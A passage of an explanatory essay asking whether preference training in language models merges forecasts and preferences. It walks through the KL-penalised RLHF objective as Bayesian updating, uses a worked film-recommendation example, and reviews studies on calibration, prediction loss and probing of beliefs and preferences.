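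Sometimes a person can reasonably treat her own action as evidence. Someone who has forgotten which cupboard holds the cups may notice her hand going to the one on the left and take that as a clue. An action is evidence of whatever influenced it, and a memory she can't otherwise recall may be guiding her hand. No such memory influences the model's random pull, so the pull doesn't provide a similar clue.

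Chat systems use special tokens to mark who wrote each turn, so a model could learn to discount its own statements. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six models how confident they were in an answer, presenting it either as the model's own or as the user's. The models were instead 16 to 27 percentage points more confident on average when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how they were asked. Three quarters of these answers were wrong, because the researchers tested all four options of each multiple-choice question.

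If the model's own answer counts as an intervention, it should add no evidence, while a user's answer might add a little, so any difference should have favoured the user's answer. The observed difference may not come from an inference about the question, since models also learn from people who stand by what they have said. Either way, marking actions as distinct from observations is not enough if the system uses the mark badly.

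### Training a preference into the weights

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then use post-training to make it a useful assistant. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the second model's predictions serve as rewards for the language model.

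Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising reward alone would put all the probability on the single best reply. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If p is the new distribution and q the base distribution, the training maximises

average reward − β × KL(p, q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which active inference uses to measure risk, and β sets the size of the penalty. Written out for each possible reply x with reward r(x), this is

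Σ p(x) × [r(x) − β ln(p(x)/q(x))]

To find the best p, define a target distribution

p\*(x) = q(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(x) = β ln(p\*(x)/q(x)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for r(x), the q terms cancel and leave

−β × KL(p, p\*) + β ln Z

The second term does not depend on p, and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is p = p\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. The trained model's probabilities are the original ones multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled to sum to 1.

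For example, a user asks for a film to watch. The base model recommends a comedy with probability 0.5, a thriller with 0.3 and a documentary with 0.2, because people recommend them about that often. The raters prefer documentary recommendations, and exp(reward/β) is 1 for the comedy, 2 for the thriller and 4 for the documentary. Multiplying each probability by its value gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and dividing by their sum, 1.9, gives new probabilities of 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42.

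This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward in place of evidence. Korbak and colleagues conclude that such training is a kind of inference, in which the model updates on the assumption that its output is optimal. But putting a preference in this form doesn't make it a fact, any more than writing utilities as probabilities does. The raters' fondness for documentaries is not evidence that people recommend them more often, and 0.42 is wrong as a forecast of what people recommend.

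Actual training only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. The general picture still seems right, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes post-training as moving probability around within the original distribution. A reply that starts with zero probability can't gain any, because multiplying zero gives zero.

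### One result, many histories

If we had only the final numbers, we couldn't work out what the base model had forecast and what the raters had favoured. All of these histories lead to the same place:

| Original probabilities (comedy, thriller, documentary) | Factors from reward | Final probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.26, 0.32, 0.42 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1.2, 1.6 | 0.26, 0.32, 0.42 |
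| 0.26, 0.32, 0.42 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.26, 0.32, 0.42 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 2.63, 1.58, 0.60 | 0.26, 0.32, 0.42 |

The final distribution doesn't even determine the order of preference. In the third history nobody preferred anything, and in the fourth the raters liked documentaries least. We can start from any distribution that gives every reply some probability and work out which rewards would have led to the final one by dividing the final probabilities by the original ones.

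Decision theorists know a milder version of the problem. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same choice fits different losses if we assume different beliefs. A doctor who treats a patient may think the illness has a probability of 0.2 and that missing it would be five times as bad as a false alarm, or she may put the probability at 0.6 and think the two mistakes equally bad. But we can ask her how likely she thinks the illness is, and she presumably has a belief about it even if nobody asks.

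The trained model is a harder case for Humeans than the doctor or the effect code. Training has overwritten the original probabilities, and the model need not store the rewards. If the three final numbers are all there is, it is hard to say that the model has a separate forecast and preference, even hidden ones.

A different system could make the same recommendations while keeping the forecast separate from the preference. Korbak and colleagues mention filtering, in which a system samples from the base model and discards unacceptable outputs. If such a system kept every documentary, half the thrillers and a quarter of the comedies, and sampled again after each rejection, it would recommend a documentary with probability 0.26, a thriller with probability 0.32 and a comedy with probability 0.42. The forecast would still be in the base model, and the preference would be in the filter.

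### How the two machines would change

A Humean can reply that beliefs and desires are dispositions, so we should look at how a system would change under new evidence or a new reward. If we switch off the filter, the filtering machine recommends the three films with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A filtering machine with a uniform base would recommend each with probability one third. The two machines behaved identically with their filters on, so this difference shows what each one forecast and what its filter favoured.

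This doesn't work for the trained model. New reward training would start from the current model and multiply 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42 by new factors, and so would Bayesian updating on new evidence. Halving the weight of documentaries gives 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, whether the cause is a report that documentaries have gone out of fashion or raters who have tired of them. The result is also the same whichever of the four histories the model had, so at the level of these three numbers, the history leaves no disposition for the Humean to point to.

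Further training on ordinary text raises a bigger problem. If the model trained for long enough on records of people recommending films at rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its probabilities would return to those numbers and it would lose its taste for documentaries, whereas a desire is supposed to persist after someone learns that other people don't share it.

The Humean's best reply is that a language model gives a distribution for every prompt, not just three probabilities for one. We can ask it what to watch and also what most people recommend. If reward training changes the first answer but leaves the second at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model still has its old forecast, in the same weights as its new preference. We can also give it evidence in the prompt without changing the weights, for instance by telling it that the cinema has cancelled the documentary. Two models that give the same answers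 to one question may well differ on others.

This limits the non-uniqueness argument to a single distribution considered on its own. But the reward formula does not guarantee that the second answer survives, so researchers have to measure whether preference training damages a model's forecasts.

### What preference training does to prediction

Most of the measurements concern calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are right. The best-known early case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 for the finding that post-training makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves.

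If we read the probability of an answer as a forecast that it is right, we should expect some loss of calibration. Take a large set of questions that look alike to a model, where answer A is right 70 per cent of the time and answer B 30 per cent. A well-calibrated base model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the factors are exp(7) and exp(3), and the probability of answering A rises to 0.99. Someone in a quiz should likewise always answer A. The 0.99 is now part of a policy for answering, and the model looks overconfident only if we still treat that number as a forecast.

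*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation by comparing three versions of one model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example replies were better calibrated than a third that was also trained on pairs of better and worse replies. Unlike preference training, prediction and imitation use a proper loss, which a model minimises by giving the true probabilities.

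This can't be the whole explanation, because if it were, asking the model directly for its confidence should avoid the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried both methods on six base models and their post-trained versions. When they read confidence from the answer probabilities, post-training and the chat format together increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 15.8 percentage points, while accuracy rose by about 5. When they asked the models directly, the post-trained versions were still less well calibrated. When the models were asked whether a given answer was true, the gap rose from 0.02 to 0.65 in one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 in Qwen3 4B. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining, so some of it depends on how the question is framed.

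*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared how well base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families and their RLHF versions predict other people's text. It used nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers and conversations with assistants. The RLHF versions did worse on all nine, even on text like that used in their own post-training. Training both kinds of model further on the target text didn't close the gap.

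That result counts against the simplest form of the Humean reply, in which the original forecast remains intact beneath the added preferences and some practice at prediction would recover it. It doesn't show that forecast and preference are one thing, because changing one part of a system can damage another. If they were one thing, the forecasts should err towards whatever the raters liked. An average prediction error doesn't show whether they do.

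Li and colleagues suspect the trade-off is fundamental. To write something long and coherent, an agent has to know roughly what it will write later, whereas a predictor's uncertainty has to match how unpredictable the text is. When they had models continue the same short prompt 100 times, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60 per cent of the RLHF continuations. When predicting their own text, the RLHF models gave the word they ranked most likely an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for base models. On human-written text, however, they spread their probability slightly more widely than the base models did.

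So the narrowing mostly affects the models' own writing, which weakens the argument for a fundamental trade-off. A speaker can know her speech by heart without knowing what the audience will ask. One fixed set of probabilities can't be both narrow and wide, but a system that can tell whose text it is continuing can use a narrow set for its own text and a wide one for other people's.

Worse prediction of text also needn't mean that a model knows less. *EvoLM* (2025) found almost no correlation between how well post-trained models predicted held-out text and how accurate they were on tasks. Some of the damage may also be avoidable. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that 12 models got better at sampling from a stated distribution after training on mathematical examples, even for distributions they hadn't seen. Sampling from a stated distribution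 is a different skill from knowing when an answer is right, but the result shows that post-training can make a model's probabilities more faithful.

### Looking for forecasts and preferences inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read some piece of information from them. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used probes to compare what models represent with what they answer, before and after post-training. The models answered badly when asked whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, and post-training made their answers worse on average, although probes could separate the two kinds of text well. When the models judged whether statements containing "not" were true, post-training instead corrected answers that several base models had got wrong.

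Laubrock copied activations between versions of the same model to find where the change was. From the middle layers onwards, the change carried over when the copied activations came from positions after the text, but not when they came from the text itself. Post-training had mostly altered how the models used information they already had, although the representation of the statements in earlier layers also contributed. This fits a Humean view that the same information can survive while its influence on behaviour changes. But the experiment compares information with answers and doesn't measure what the models prefer.

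Editing a forecast is a more direct test. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes inserting a different prior belief into the hidden states of a model trained to reason in a Bayesian way. The model's recommendations changed to those the new belief implied, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, while inserting a random vector had almost no effect. A comparison model responded less to such edits, so a belief found inside a model may have little effect on its recommendations.

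Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, estimated beliefs and values separately in a model that had to fetch a key and get through a locked door on a grid. They used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, and its moves to estimate how much it valued each position. After the model reasoned in writing, its moves fitted these estimates better, and the average value lost by not making the best move fell from 0.47 to 0.27. However, its represented position became harder to read, with exact matches falling from 35 to 13 per cent. This suggests that reasoning changed how belief and value led to action rather than sharpening the belief. But the estimated values predicted only 45 per cent of new moves, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and editing the model's activations gave the researchers limited control over its behaviour.

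Prompts allow a rough version of both tests. Yamin and colleagues asked four models separately for the probability of an illness and for a diagnosis, then worked out which costs would make sense of their decisions. They then told the models either how costly each kind of mistake was or how probable the illness was. Stating the costs looked much like changing preferences while holding beliefs fixed. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.91, which was partly so high because the researchers estimated the new costs from the same decisions. The correlation was 0.56 when they used the costs stated in the prompt instead.

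Stating the probability in the prompt should have changed only the models' beliefs. When the researchers assumed this, their predictions failed, with a correlation of −0.26. They had to let the implied costs change too, because the models became less willing to put off a diagnosis once the prompt contained a number. New information thus shifted something that looks like a preference. A Humean can reply that the prompt had two separate effects, one on belief and one on preference, but the two are still harder to separate in these models than in a textbook decision-maker.

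The clearest case of editing a preference is in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had two models choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction in the activations that predicted the choices. In Gemma-3-27B, adding this direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other raised the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to 0.99. The same edit had no comparable effect in Qwen-3.5-122B. Telling the models "you adore cheese" raised the scores of cheese-related tasks along this direction, as expected if it measures preference.

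The same direction also separated true statements from false ones in both models. Gilg and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a single axis in another model that influenced both value judgements and truth judgements. Perhaps these models have one scale of approval, on which liking something and accepting it as true are hard to tell apart. That would be much closer to a besire than anything in the tone experiments. But developers train assistants to give true answers, and the test statements were things for the model to say, so a high score may show only that the model prefers saying what is true. Gilg and colleagues also found several independent directions that tracked preference, so the one they used may not be the only way to change preferences.

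A better test would use an outcome that the model neither asserts nor brings about, such as rain tomorrow. Researchers could push the activations for rain towards "preferred" and ask for a forecast. If the model gave rain a higher probability than before, it would have something like wishful thinking built in. If its forecast stayed the same but it started recommending whatever goes best with rain, the edit would have changed only the preference.
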